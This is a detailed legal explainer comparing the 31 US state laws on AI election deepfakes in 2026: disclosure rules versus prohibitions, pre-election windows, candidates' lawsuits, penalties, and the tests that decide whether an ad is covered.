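# Disclosure rules and candidate lawsuits in US state election deepfake laws

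## What state election deepfake laws do, and how the 31 are counted

State election deepfake laws limit the use of artificial intelligence to fake a political candidate's face or voice. Texas enacted the first in 2019. By July 2026, 31 US states had one, according to Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*, citing Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for these laws. Most of the laws allow deepfakes that carry a notice about the use of AI, while a few ban them outright. Many apply only in the weeks before an election, and most let the depicted candidate sue.

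In 2026 the campaign of Texas lieutenant governor Dan Patrick, a Republican, ran AI-generated attack ads that falsely showed his Democratic opponent, state representative Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September under the state's deepfake law, as Walker reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (2026). The campaign later removed the ads, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody".

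How the law treats such an ad depends on whether a disclaimer would make it legal, whether it ran close enough to the election, and who can act against it. Texas bans certain election deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, even if they carry a disclaimer. Goodwin argues that the 30 days are counted back from the start of early voting, not from Election Day on November 3, which could determine whether the ban covers ads that ran in September. The Texas law is criminal, so after a complaint a prosecutor decides whether to act. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine of $4,000 or both, according to the Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns*. In Washington State, according to the same table, a candidate can sue for an order against the ad and for damages.

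Rules on AI in campaign ads differ by state. In June 2026 Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, posted an AI-generated video of himself driving a tractor toward a fallen Governor Gretchen Whitmer. Michigan requires a disclosure, and the video ended with the legal notice, spoken by an AI version of the state's attorney general (Hermani, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*, 2026). North Carolina has no statute prohibiting AI in campaign ads, so when the Democratic challenger Jessica Bichler sent a cease-and-desist letter in August over a state senator's AI-generated ads, she had no deepfake law to cite.

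### The terms

An *election deepfake* is a realistic image, video or audio clip, made or altered with AI, that depicts a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. Many statutes use a wider term, *synthetic media*, for content that software generated or substantially altered, whether or not it deceives anyone. For example, an AI-made crowd scene behind a candidate's real speech is synthetic media but not an election deepfake. Some statutes do not mention AI by name, as Kuckuk (2025) told a committee of Utah legislators in *Deepfakes in Elections*.

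A *disclaimer* is a notice on an ad that AI made or altered it. A *disclosure rule* allows an election deepfake if it carries the required disclaimer. A *prohibition* forbids a deceptive election deepfake even with one. In the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), a University of Denver policy scholar gives the hypothetical example of a deepfake video in which a candidate confesses to a bribe. In Louisiana, if the candidate is running for state or local office, a clear warning about the AI can satisfy the disclosure law, and the video can keep circulating. In Maryland, the label would not by itself make the video lawful. The scholar adds that a disclaimer informs voters how the ad was made, but not whether its accusations are true.

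The *pre-election window* is the number of days before an election during which a law applies. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* reports that 90 days is the most common length among states that set a window. A *satire exemption* is a clause that exempts satire and parody from a deepfake law. Patrick's spokesperson used the words "obvious parody" to make that kind of defense.

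A *private right of action* is a statutory right to sue without waiting for the state to act. Under these laws, the depicted candidate usually holds it. Such a candidate mostly wants an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something, such as running an ad. Because an ordinary lawsuit can outlast a campaign, the faster kinds of injunction matter most. A *temporary restraining order* is an emergency injunction that lasts days, and a judge can sometimes grant it before hearing the other side. A *preliminary injunction* comes after a hearing, goes to a party likely to win, and lasts until the court decides the case. Some candidates may also ask for *declaratory relief*, a court's formal statement of a fact or right, for example that a recording is not really the candidate. Such a ruling doesn't by itself take an ad off the air, but the candidate can show it to reporters.

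Two more terms come up in challenges to the laws themselves. *Strict scrutiny* is the hardest constitutional test for a law that restricts speech. It requires the state to have a compelling interest and to pursue it by the least restrictive means. *Section 230* is the federal statute that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. In practice, it pushes candidates to sue the people who made, paid for or posted a deepfake rather than the site that hosts it.

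### Enactment from 2019 to 2026

Texas passed its law in June 2019 and California followed in October. No other state enacted one until 2023, when Washington, Minnesota and Michigan did. Many more states followed in 2024, the year New Hampshire voters received robocalls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The table gives the year of each state's first enacted law. The dates come from the June 15, 2026 version of Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a list of state bills. The running total includes Hawaii and Massachusetts, whose laws are no longer in force.

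| Year | States enacting their first election deepfake law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Texas, California | 2 |
| 2023 | Washington, Minnesota, Michigan | 5 |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | 21 |
| 2025 | Kentucky, South Dakota, North Dakota, Montana, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island | 28 |
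| 2026 | Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland, Louisiana | 33 |

Election deepfake bills had bipartisan support in every state that passed one, according to Public Citizen, but some governors opposed them. Louisiana's governor vetoed two in June 2024, two years before the state enacted its law, and Virginia's governor vetoed two in March 2025.

For most of this period the statutes had little effect. Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, which reviewed the elections just past, called them largely symbolic and found no apparent prosecutions for manipulated media. The 2026 midterms were a harder test because the laws had much more material to cover. By early September the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had identified at least 164 political ads created or enhanced with AI, backed by nearly $80 million in spending, according to figures published by the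 Kansas Press Association. About seven in ten carried no AI disclosure, but these were not necessarily violations, because the count includes ads that use AI without impersonating anyone and ads in states with no law.

### No general federal rule

Federal law sets no general standard for these ads. The law firm Wiley said so in a client alert at the end of June 2026, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), and this was still true when Walker wrote on October 2, a month before the election. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Matthew Shapanka, a lawyer at the firm Covington, starts from the absence of federal rules and says campaigns and their vendors have to work with old rules that legislators wrote for other problems.

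The Federal Election Commission, which regulates money in federal races, might have issued a rule on election deepfakes, but it was unable to do so during the campaign. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* reported that the commission had only two members left in October and could not enforce even existing campaign finance law.

Existing federal law is narrower. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls count as "artificial" under an existing telephone statute, which allows regulators to restrict or penalize such calls, according to *Deepfake Crackdowns*. The ruling would not cover television ads or posts on X. The Take It Down Act, Congress's first deepfake law, took effect in May 2026 and concerns nonconsensual intimate images. Proposals to regulate election deepfakes have existed for years. The National Conference of State Legislatures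 (NCSL) listed a federal bill in 2024 that would have made it a crime to distribute paid political messages with materially deceptive AI audio. House Democrats planned to push an election deepfake bill in 2027 if they won the chamber, as Curi and Deehan reported in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (2026).

Congress has come closer to blocking the state laws than to passing a federal one. In May 2025, a House committee took up a budget provision that would have barred states from enforcing many AI safeguards for ten years. A year later, Public Citizen was still protesting attempts by the Trump administration and some Republicans to override state AI laws.

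The lack of a federal rule matters most to candidates for federal office in states whose own laws don't cover them. Louisiana's law, for example, excludes federal races, so neither state nor federal law requires an AI warning on a fabricated video of a congressional candidate there.

### How the count comes to 31

Public Citizen's table lists bills but gives no total of states. Counting the states with at least one enacted bill in the June 2026 version gives 33, as in the table above. The count of 31 leaves out two states whose laws are no longer in effect. Hawaii's entry is marked "Struck down", after a court ruling on free speech grounds, and the measure Massachusetts passed in November 2024 expired in February 2025.

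Other evidence supports this reading. Pluribus News gave Public Citizen's figure as 31 in July. That month, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026) reported a separate count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, which found that 33 states had enacted laws on political deepfakes and that those of Massachusetts and Hawaii were no longer in effect. Public Citizen's total also stayed the same through most of the campaign. The only newly enacted bill in its *Tracker*, as updated on October 21, is a September bill from California, which was already on the list.

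Public Citizen has not always counted this way. In May 2025, Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* listed Montana as the 25th state. That total is correct only if Hawaii and Massachusetts are included, although the Massachusetts law had lapsed three months earlier. In May 2026, Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* listed Maryland as the 30th, which is correct only if both are excluded. Seven states enacted laws in the year between the two announcements, not the five that the totals suggest. By the method used for Montana, Maryland would have been the 32nd state and Louisiana, a month later, the 33rd.

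The National Conference of State Legislatures also counted 31 states in June 2026, but its list differs from Public Citizen's. The conference's list consisted of 29 states with laws in effect plus California and Hawaii, where courts had struck laws down, as Curi and Deehan showed. Public Citizen's list leaves out Hawaii. Since the two totals are equal, Public Citizen must include at least one state that the conference does not, but the published totals don't show which.

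Whether to count California is a matter of judgment. A federal judge blocked its statute against deceptive election content and, for the two platforms that had sued, a second statute that required large platforms to block such content. The rulings that Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* describes do not cover a third statute, AB 2355, which requires political committees to put a disclaimer on AI-generated ads. Public Citizen includes California in its 31, while the legislatures' map shows it as a state whose law has been struck down. A campaign running ads there would be unwise to rely on the map, because the disclaimer requirement may still apply.

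The National Conference of State Legislatures divides its 31 states into 28 with disclosure rules and three with prohibitions (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas). The 28 include California and Hawaii, whose rules are not in effect, so by this count 26 states have a disclosure rule in effect. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, also counts 31 states, including some whose laws courts have blocked, but it lists Oregon among the prohibitions. Ryan reports four states whose bans make no exception for a disclaimer, and one of them appears to be California.

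The lists differ more over which kinds of law qualify. All are meant to cover election laws, but a general law can also apply to a campaign ad. New Jersey made it a crime in April 2025 to produce or spread certain deepfakes. WashU Law's *Political Media* includes that statute in its table of laws on AI in political media, but Public Citizen shows no enacted law in New Jersey. Virginia is also absent from the 31, because of the vetoes and another bill that failed in March 2026. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a candidate imitated in an ad there could still sue over the use of her likeness, much as an owner sues over a trademark. Hawaii has taken this route since losing its election law. In July 2026 it prohibited deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Some of the general laws are much older than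 the technology. Wisconsin has had a statute against false representations of candidates since 1973, and the Montana Legislature's researchers listed it beside the new AI laws when they looked for models in 2024.

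## The 31 laws compared state by state

The count was still 31 on Election Day, when *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Gardner and Cleland, 2026) cited it. The table below lists the main terms of each state's law. The entries for Alabama, Arizona and California come from the statutes. For 14 other states they come mainly from the Montana Legislature's July 2024 table, and for Delaware and New Hampshire from the statutory language that Tech Policy Press quotes.

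The 12 states that passed laws in 2025 and 2026 are harder to classify because the most detailed comparisons predate those laws. For most of them, the entry "disclosure" relies on the National Conference of State Legislatures, which classified three states' laws as prohibitions and those of the other states with laws as disclosure rules, as Axios reported in August 2026. Most of the start dates come from WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*.

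An asterisk marks an entry based on a secondary summary or an earlier version of the law. A question mark means the term is unconfirmed and a campaign should check the statute. "None listed" means an official summary mentions no such term, though the statute may still contain one.

| State | Law | Type | Pre-election window | May the depicted candidate sue? | Other enforcers and penalties | Status in late 2026 |
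|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | HB 172 (2024) | Disclosure | 90 days | Yes, for an injunction | Attorney general, other injured candidates and voter groups may sue; misdemeanor, or felony if repeated within five years | In force since Oct. 2024 |
| Arizona | SB 1359, HB 2394 (2024) | Disclosure | 90 days (SB 1359) | Yes, for declaratory relief (HB 2394) | Civil penalty for each day without the disclosure (SB 1359) | In force since June 2024 |
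| California | AB 730 (2019), AB 2355 (2024) | Disclosure | 60 days (AB 730) | Yes, for an injunction and damages (AB 730) | None in AB 730; ? for AB 2355 | AB 730 in force until 2031; a separate prohibition blocked, then amended |
| Colorado | HB 1147 (2024) | Disclosure | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | Yes, for an injunction and damages | Civil penalty of at least $100, or at least 10% of spending on the ad | In force since July 2024 |
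| Delaware | HB 316 (2024) | Disclosure* | Yes*, length ? | Injunctions available*, to whom ? | ? | In force |
| Florida | HB 919 (2024) | Disclosure | None listed | None listed | First-degree misdemeanor | In force since July 2024 |
| Idaho | HB 664 (2024) | Disclosure* | None listed* | Yes, for an injunction and damages* | None listed* | In force |
| Indiana | HB 1133 (2024) | Disclosure | None listed | Yes, for an injunction and damages | None listed | In force |
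| Kentucky | SB 4 (2025) | Disclosure* | ? | ? | ? | In force since Dec. 2025 |
| Louisiana | HB 459 (2026) | Disclosure* | ? | ? | District attorneys; up to $2,000, two years in prison or both* | In force* |
| Maine | LD 517 (2026) | Disclosure* | ? | ? | ? | Enacted March 2026 |
| Maryland | SB 141 (2026) | Prohibition* | None* | No* | State only; up to $5,000, five years in prison or both* | In force since June 2026 |
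| Michigan | HB 5144 (2023) | Disclosure | 90 days | Yes, for an injunction | Up to 90 days in jail, $500 or both; up to five years, $1,000 or both if repeated within five years | In force |
| Minnesota | HF 1370 (2023), amended by HF 4772 (2024) | Prohibition | 90 days* | Yes, for an injunction* | Up to 90 days in jail, $1,000 or both, more if repeated*; loss of nomination or office* | In force, under challenge |
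| Mississippi | SB 2577 (2024) | Disclosure | 90 days | Yes, for an injunction | Up to one year, $5,000 or both; more if repeated or meant to cause violence | In force since July 2024 |
| Montana | SB 25 (2025) | Disclosure* | 60 days for certain elections* | ? | ? | In force since Oct. 2025 |
| Nevada | AB 73 (2025) | Disclosure* | ? | ? | ? | In force since Jan. 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1432, HB 1596 (2024) | Disclosure* | 90 days* | Yes, for an injunction* | ? | In force |
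| New Mexico | HB 182 (2024) | Disclosure | 90 days (summaries conflict) | ? (summaries conflict) | Ethics commission may seek an injunction; up to $1,000 per violation and $20,000 in total; criminal penalties* | In force since May 2024 |
| New York | Budget bill, Part MM (2024) | Disclosure | None listed | Yes, for an injunction and legal costs | None listed | In force since April 2024 |
| North Dakota | HB 1167 (2025) | Disclosure* | ? | ? | ? | In force since Aug. 2025 |
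| Oregon | SB 1571 (2024) | Disclosure* | None listed* | Yes, for an injunction* | Civil penalty up to $10,000 | In force since March 2024 |
| Pennsylvania | SB 649 (2025) | ? | ? | ? | ? | Enacted July 2025 |
| Rhode Island | HB 5872, S 816 (2025) | Disclosure* | ? | ? | ? | In force since July 2025 |
| South Dakota | SB 164 (2025) | Disclosure* | ? | ? | ? | In force since July 2025 |
| Tennessee | SB 1624 / HB 1513 (2026) | ? | ? | ? | ? | Enacted March 2026 |
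| Texas | SB 751 (2019) | Prohibition | 30 days | None listed | Up to one year in prison, $4,000 or both | In force |
| Utah | SB 131 (2024) | Disclosure* | None listed* | Injunctions available*, to whom ? | Civil penalty up to $1,000 per violation | In force since May 2024 |
| Vermont | S 23 (2026) | Disclosure* | ? | ? | ? | In force since March 2026 |
| Washington | SB 5152 (2023) | Disclosure | None listed | Yes, for an injunction and damages | None listed | In force |
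| Wisconsin | AB 664 (2024) | Disclosure | None listed | Injunctions available*, to whom ? | Forfeiture up to $1,000 per violation | In force since March 2024 |

### The tallies

| Feature | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | 26 | All except the five in the next two rows |
| Prohibition | 3 | Maryland, Minnesota, Texas |
| Type unconfirmed | 2 | Pennsylvania, Tennessee |
| 90-day window | 7 | Alabama, Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico |
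| Another window | 4 | California, Colorado, Montana, Texas |
| Window of unconfirmed length | 1 | Delaware |
| No window, or none listed | 9 | Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Maryland, New York, Oregon, Utah, Washington, Wisconsin |
| Window unconfirmed | 10 | Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Nevada, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota, Tennessee, Vermont |
| Depicted candidate may sue | 13 | Alabama, Arizona, California, Colorado, Idaho, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New York, Oregon, Washington |
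| Enforcement by the state alone, or no candidate suit listed | 3 | Florida, Maryland, Texas |
| Candidate's right to sue unconfirmed | 15 | Delaware, New Mexico, Utah, Wisconsin and the remaining 11 states |

The confirmed numbers for windows and lawsuits are minimums. In January 2026, Ballotpedia found that more than half of the 28 states it counted, or at least 15, applied their laws only within a set number of days before an election. The table has 12 confirmed states with such a window, so even if Ballotpedia also counted Hawaii and Massachusetts, at least one more state must have one.

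The same caution applies to the count of 13 states where a candidate can sue. Wiley wrote in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* that depicted candidates can sue in most states with these laws. A majority of the 31 is at least 16, so Wiley is right if at least three of the 15 unconfirmed states allow such suits. This seems likely, since Tech Policy Press lists injunctions among the remedies in Delaware, New Mexico, Utah and Wisconsin.

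### Disclosure rules that look like bans

Legislators often write a disclosure rule as a ban with an exception, which helps explain why summaries classify some states differently. The Alabama Legislature's *HB172* (2024) forbids people to distribute materially deceptive media unless it carries a disclaimer. Idaho bans synthetic media in campaign communications but makes a disclaimer an affirmative defense, so a defendant can escape liability by proving that the ad carried one. South Dakota called its bill "An Act to Prohibit the Use of a Deepfake to Influence an Election", yet the National Conference of State Legislatures does not list the state among those with prohibitions.

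Oregon's SB 1571 belongs with the disclosure rules, although MultiState lists it as a prohibition. According to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026), the law requires candidates to disclose their use of AI in campaign ads. The Montana Legislature also classifies it as a disclosure rule, but links to the bill as introduced. The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) divided the first 20 states into 17 with labeling requirements and three with prohibitions, and Oregon was not one of the three.

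R Street listed California, Minnesota and Texas as the three states with prohibitions. Since then, a federal court has permanently blocked California's prohibition and Maryland has enacted one, so the three states are now Maryland, Minnesota and Texas.

Even under a disclosure rule, a disclaimer doesn't always fully protect an advertiser. In Wisconsin, an ad with the required notice can still violate the state's 1973 statute, according to the Montana Legislature. In Louisiana, a warning likewise doesn't excuse violations of other laws, according to the Kansas Press Association's article on the state's new statute.

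### The three prohibitions

Each of the three prohibitions covers only some fakes of candidates. The Texas ban covers only video and applies to a person who both creates the deepfake and has it published, with the aim of harming a candidate or influencing the result. Minnesota's ban applies when the depicted person has not consented and the distributor intends to injure a candidate or influence an election.

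Maryland's law applies all year but requires prosecutors to prove more. The accused must have knowingly or recklessly created, used or spread the deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing how someone votes. The law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition but does not define harm, so misleading voters about a candidate is not automatically a crime.

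Two of these states, Maryland and Texas, have a ban but do not let candidates sue. Wiley reports that only the state can enforce Maryland's law, and the Kansas Press Association's account of that law likewise mentions criminal penalties and powers for election officials but no right for candidates to sue. The Montana Legislature lists only criminal penalties for Texas, which is consistent with Vikki Goodwin's decision to file a criminal complaint.

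Minnesota lets people seek injunctions. The 90-day window and jail terms in the table may be out of date because they come from a version of the statute that the Montana Legislature summarized and that expired in August 2024. A 2024 amendment added the loss of a nomination or office for candidates who violate the law, according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station.

### California's overlapping statutes

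The oldest of California's several election deepfake laws is the safest for a candidate to use. AB 730 of 2019 created a disclosure rule that applies in the 60 days before an election. A candidate whose voice or likeness appears in a deceptive recording can sue for an injunction and damages. The rule would have expired on January 1, 2027, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026), signed on September 19, extended it to 2031. The court rulings against California concerned two other statutes, both from 2024.

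Wiley's statement that anyone can sue in California seems to rest on one of those later statutes, AB 2839. The California Legislature's *§ 20012* (2024), which AB 2839 added to the Elections Code, originally allowed lawsuits by anyone who received the deceptive content, by election officials, and by candidates and committees taking part in the election. A federal judge permanently blocked enforcement of AB 2839 in August 2025, ten months before Wiley published its alert. At that point, only the depicted candidate could sue under AB 730.

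The legislature then rewrote the blocked section in AB 502, which became law on the same day as the extension of the older rule. LegiScan's *CA AB502* describes the bill as an urgency measure that takes effect immediately. In *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed an earlier draft and said it would narrow the prohibition. It is unconfirmed whether the final version lets any recipient sue, or whether the court's order stops the state from enforcing it. If the section survives and still bans deepfakes that carry a disclaimer, California will again be a prohibition state. For now, the 2019 law gives a depicted candidate a firmer basis for a lawsuit.

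### Conflicting entries for other states

Some summaries combine separate laws. Wiley says that a candidate imitated in Montana could sue over the use of her likeness, but that right comes from a statute on the use of names, voices and likenesses. WashU Law lists that statute separately from the state's election deepfake law, SB 25, so Wiley's statement does not show whether SB 25 itself allows a suit.

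For Arizona, the Montana Legislature describes only HB 2394 and mentions elections within 180 days. Under that statute, the Arizona Legislature's *Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions*, a plaintiff needs only one of five grounds for preliminary relief, one of which is an election within 180 days. SB 1359, the Arizona Legislature's *Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions*, imposes the disclosure duty and sets the 90-day window.

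Colorado's window is 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. The Montana Legislature lists only the 60 days, but a memo from the Wyoming Legislative Service Office (2024) lists both periods, as do Tech Policy Press and MultiState. Tech Policy Press says the state allows civil penalties but not injunctions, while the Montana Legislature says candidates can seek an injunction and damages. The table follows the Montana Legislature because its summary is official.

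Sources differ on when New Mexico's law applies. The Montana Legislature reports a 90-day window, while Tech Policy Press quotes a period of 30 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election. The two figures may come from different clauses, since HB 182 amended a longer campaign reporting act. A cautious campaign would plan for 90 days. As for lawsuits, the Montana Legislature mentions only the state ethics commission, but KTVZ reports that victims can seek a court order.

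Bill numbers are another source of error. The Montana Legislature's entry for Idaho links to HB 426, which legislators reintroduced twice before passing it as HB 664. WashU Law's entry for Idaho cites a law on explicit synthetic media. For Utah, the Montana Legislature cites HB 329, while Public Citizen and WashU Law cite SB 131.

### What a violation costs

At least nine states have criminal penalties: Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Maryland allows up to five years in prison for a first conviction. Michigan allows up to 90 days in jail and a $500 fine for a first offense, and up to five years for a repeat offense.

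Civil penalties are often small compared with the cost of advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's figures for ads made or enhanced with AI work out to almost $490,000 per ad. A few expensive campaigns may have pushed up that average, and many of the ads were not deepfakes. Still, Wisconsin and Utah cap the penalty at $1,000 per violation, which a well-funded campaign could treat as a minor expense.

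Colorado comes closest to solving this problem because it ties the penalty to spending. If a campaign pays to promote an unlabeled deepfake, the penalty is at least 10% of what it paid, or about $49,000 for an ad of average cost. Arizona imposes a penalty for each day the ad runs without its disclosure.

### The five laws of 2026

Older comparisons leave out the five states that enacted their first laws in 2026.

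Maine enacted LD 517 in March. Public Citizen describes it as a carryover of LD 1690, which failed in May 2025. The law appears to require disclosure, but its pre-election window and enforcement terms are unconfirmed.

**Vermont's** S 23 passed the Senate in March 2025 and the House that June, and took effect on March 5, 2026. Its title, "An Act Relating to the Use of Synthetic Media in Elections", shows that legislators wrote it for campaigns. Another bill, which would have put requirements on platforms, failed in May.

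**Tennessee's** SB 1624 and its House companion, HB 1513, were introduced in January and enacted in March. Public Citizen counts the law as an election deepfake law, but whether it applies only to elections is unconfirmed.

**Maryland.** SB 141 added the criminal prohibition described above to a 2024 law on election misinformation. It lets the state's top election administrator ask a court to order the removal of misinformation, though not from online services that host other people's posts. The administrator must also publicly correct false information about voting procedures, results or rights after receiving a credible report of it.

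**Louisiana.** HB 459, enacted in June, requires an AI warning on printed, online and broadcast messages that falsely depict a candidate and urge people to vote for or against one. Local district attorneys generally decide whether to prosecute. The criminal penalties apply to violators found to have damaged a candidate's reputation or deceived voters. A separate law from May covers campaign calls that use AI to imitate a public figure's voice. The state ethics board can fine violators up to $2,500 the first time and $5,000 after that.

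### Whether Pennsylvania and Tennessee have true election laws

Pennsylvania's SB 649 probably applies beyond elections. When it became law in July 2025, an election deepfake bill, HB 811, had just passed the House. HB 811 was still pending in June 2026, and legislators had introduced another such bill, SB 1332, in May. They may have kept trying because SB 649 was not written for campaigns. The newer bills are weak evidence of this, however, because Texas legislators also kept introducing election deepfake bills after passing one in 2019.

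The National Conference of State Legislatures counts 26 disclosure rules in effect. The table above has 25 without California, or 27 if Pennsylvania and Tennessee both belong there. If the two lists agree on every other state, the conference must count one of these two and omit the other, more likely Pennsylvania because its election bill is unfinished. Until someone checks both statutes, a candidate in either state should not assume that the law gives her an election-specific remedy.

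### States that came close

In 2026, bills also advanced in several states that are not in the table. The Massachusetts House passed two in February, but Curi and Deehan reported that the Senate had not acted on them by late August. Illinois legislators folded their deepfake proposals into a broader elections bill in May, which Public Citizen did not list as enacted in June. Alaska's SB 64 passed both chambers, but legislators had removed its deepfake provision. Bills in Iowa and Missouri each passed one chamber before failing in the spring.

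## Deciding whether an ad is covered

To decide whether a state's law covers an AI-made ad, a lawyer has to check how the ad was made, whom it shows, how real it looks, what its maker knew and intended, who paid for or posted it, and whether an exemption applies. The law usually applies only if the ad meets every condition.

Disclosure rules in three states apply under quite different conditions. Arizona's applies to a creator who distributes what "the person knows is a deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" of a candidate on the ballot (Arizona Legislature, *16-1024. Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions*). Montana's SB 25 covers those "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor an ad that they "knew or should have known is a deepfake" (Montana Legislature, *13-35-802. Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications*,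 2025). California's AB 2355 applies only when a political committee "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" an ad with certain AI content (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 2355*, 2024).

Montana's law is in a weaker position than the other two. A federal judge found it likely unconstitutional in September 2026 and barred the state from enforcing it against former legislator Dan Bartel and his political committee, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Other campaigns still have to follow the law.

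### AI or any manipulation

California's law covers only AI, but Arizona's and Montana's also cover "other digital technology", so a Photoshop forgery can be covered there. However, Arizona requires a disclosure that AI generated some of the content, and Montana's fixed wording attributes the editing to AI. A committee that used only Photoshop would therefore have to include an inaccurate notice to comply.

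Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, thinks the technology shouldn't matter. In *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026), he says an actor can deceive voters as well as AI can. None of the three statutes clearly covers an actor who impersonates a candidate in front of an ordinary camera.

Small edits don't bring an ad under these laws. California excludes cosmetic adjustments, color edits, cropping and resizing. *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401* (Bainbridge and Norton, 2026) reports that the first draft of AB 2355 was much broader, and that legislators worried a camera's AI autofocus would trigger the disclaimer. Bainbridge and Norton are lawyers at the California Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces the law. Montana likewise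 excludes minimal AI edits that don't materially change what a reasonable person understands. But a California committee can't avoid the disclaimer by retouching an AI image by hand, according to *§ 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), a regulation the commission adopted in August 2026.

### A candidate on the ballot

Arizona's law applies only to deepfakes of a candidate who will be on the ballot in the coming election. Montana's also covers political parties. The Montana Legislature's *13-35-801. Definitions* (2025) counts current officeholders as candidates, but the rule itself applies only to a candidate or party "on the ballot", so it probably does not cover a fake of a governor midway through her term. Neither law covers a fake of an election official announcing the wrong voting date, unless that official is also a candidate.

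In California, an ad can need a disclaimer even if it shows no candidate. At the hearing where the California Fair Political Practices Commission adopted its regulation, Norton gave the example of an AI image of the State Capitol on fire. An ad that presented the fire as real would need the disclaimer, according to the commission's *Minutes of Hearing, Public Session* (2026). But the commission's chair, Adam Silver, said in Campaigns & Elections' *Q&A* that it can't really regulate federal campaigns, so a candidate for Congress shouldn't expect it to act on an opponent's ad.

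### Whether a reasonable person would believe it

Most of these laws cover only fakes that could pass for real. Judges consider how the ad would seem to a reasonable person, meaning an ordinary viewer of average judgment, so a candidate doesn't have to find a voter who fell for it. Arizona's law covers only a "realistic but false" image or recording that its maker calculated to mislead such a person. California's law covers entirely AI-generated media only if it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic". It covers real media altered by AI only if the change would give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of it.

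California's commission had to explain these words because it was receiving complaints about AI-altered images in ads without disclaimers. Its regulation lists three things that meet the test:

- an identifiable person saying or doing something that he or she did not say or do;
- a realistic depiction of something that did not exist, occur or appear as shown;
- an identifiable person whose appearance or voice differs materially from the unaltered media.

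Norton's examples at the hearing are more useful than the list. A committee may use AI to adjust a candidate's smile without adding a disclaimer. It needs one if it changes the signs in a real photograph of a rally so that the event looks materially different, or if it generates a statement in the candidate's voice. An anonymous AI narrator needs no disclaimer, but a narrator presented as a local business owner might. A generic AI-generated classroom scene also needs none unless the text around it changes its meaning. Silver draws the line here because people would start to ignore disclaimers if every ad that used AI carried one.

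Montana's wording is harder to apply. One part of its definition says a deepfake must appear to a reasonable person to depict something "that did not occur in reality". Read literally, this covers an image that every viewer recognizes as fake. Montana's definition of synthetic media requires a realistic result, but a deepfake can also consist of "AI-generated content", which has a separate definition without that requirement.

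Even when a law is clearly worded, viewers differ in whether a deepfake fools them. In October 2025 someone posted a six-second deepfake in which Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, promised that people wouldn't recognize the state by the end of her next term. Political insiders could tell from the voice and the slightly uncanny smile that it was fake, but it was realistic enough to fool average voters, according to the Arizona Capitol Times.

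An ad from Kentucky's Republican congressional primary in May 2026 raises the same difficulty. A super PAC accused Representative Thomas Massie of being in a "throuple" with two Democratic congresswomen, and used AI to show him escorting them into a room. Many viewers would dismiss this as a crude joke. Massie, who lost, said that AI videos of this kind worked on older voters (Schneid, 2026, *These Strange A.I. Videos Boosted Spencer Pratt's Campaign*). A losing candidate's explanation is weak evidence that the ad fooled anyone, but a judge would still have to decide how much a reasonable person knows about Massie.

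### Knowledge and intent

Violations of Arizona's law are the hardest of the three to prove because the creator must know the content is false, intend to injure the candidate's reputation, and design the content to mislead. So a campaign worker who believed a fake photograph was real has not broken the law.

In Montana, a worker who didn't realize that a picture was fake might still have broken the law if he "should have known". This is a standard of carelessness, so a committee can't protect itself by never asking its designer where a picture came from. However, Montana also requires an intent to injure the reputation of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter". Someone who doesn't realize that a picture is fake can hardly intend to deceive anyone with it, but he can intend to damage the candidate it shows, so the carelessness standard matters most for attack ads.

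California's AB 2355 has no intent requirement. Silver said at the hearing that the test is how a reasonable person would understand the media, regardless of what the political committee intended. This makes a case much quicker to prove, because the commission needs only the ad and the facts behind it, while evidence of intent may be in private emails. It also means a committee can violate the law by accident.

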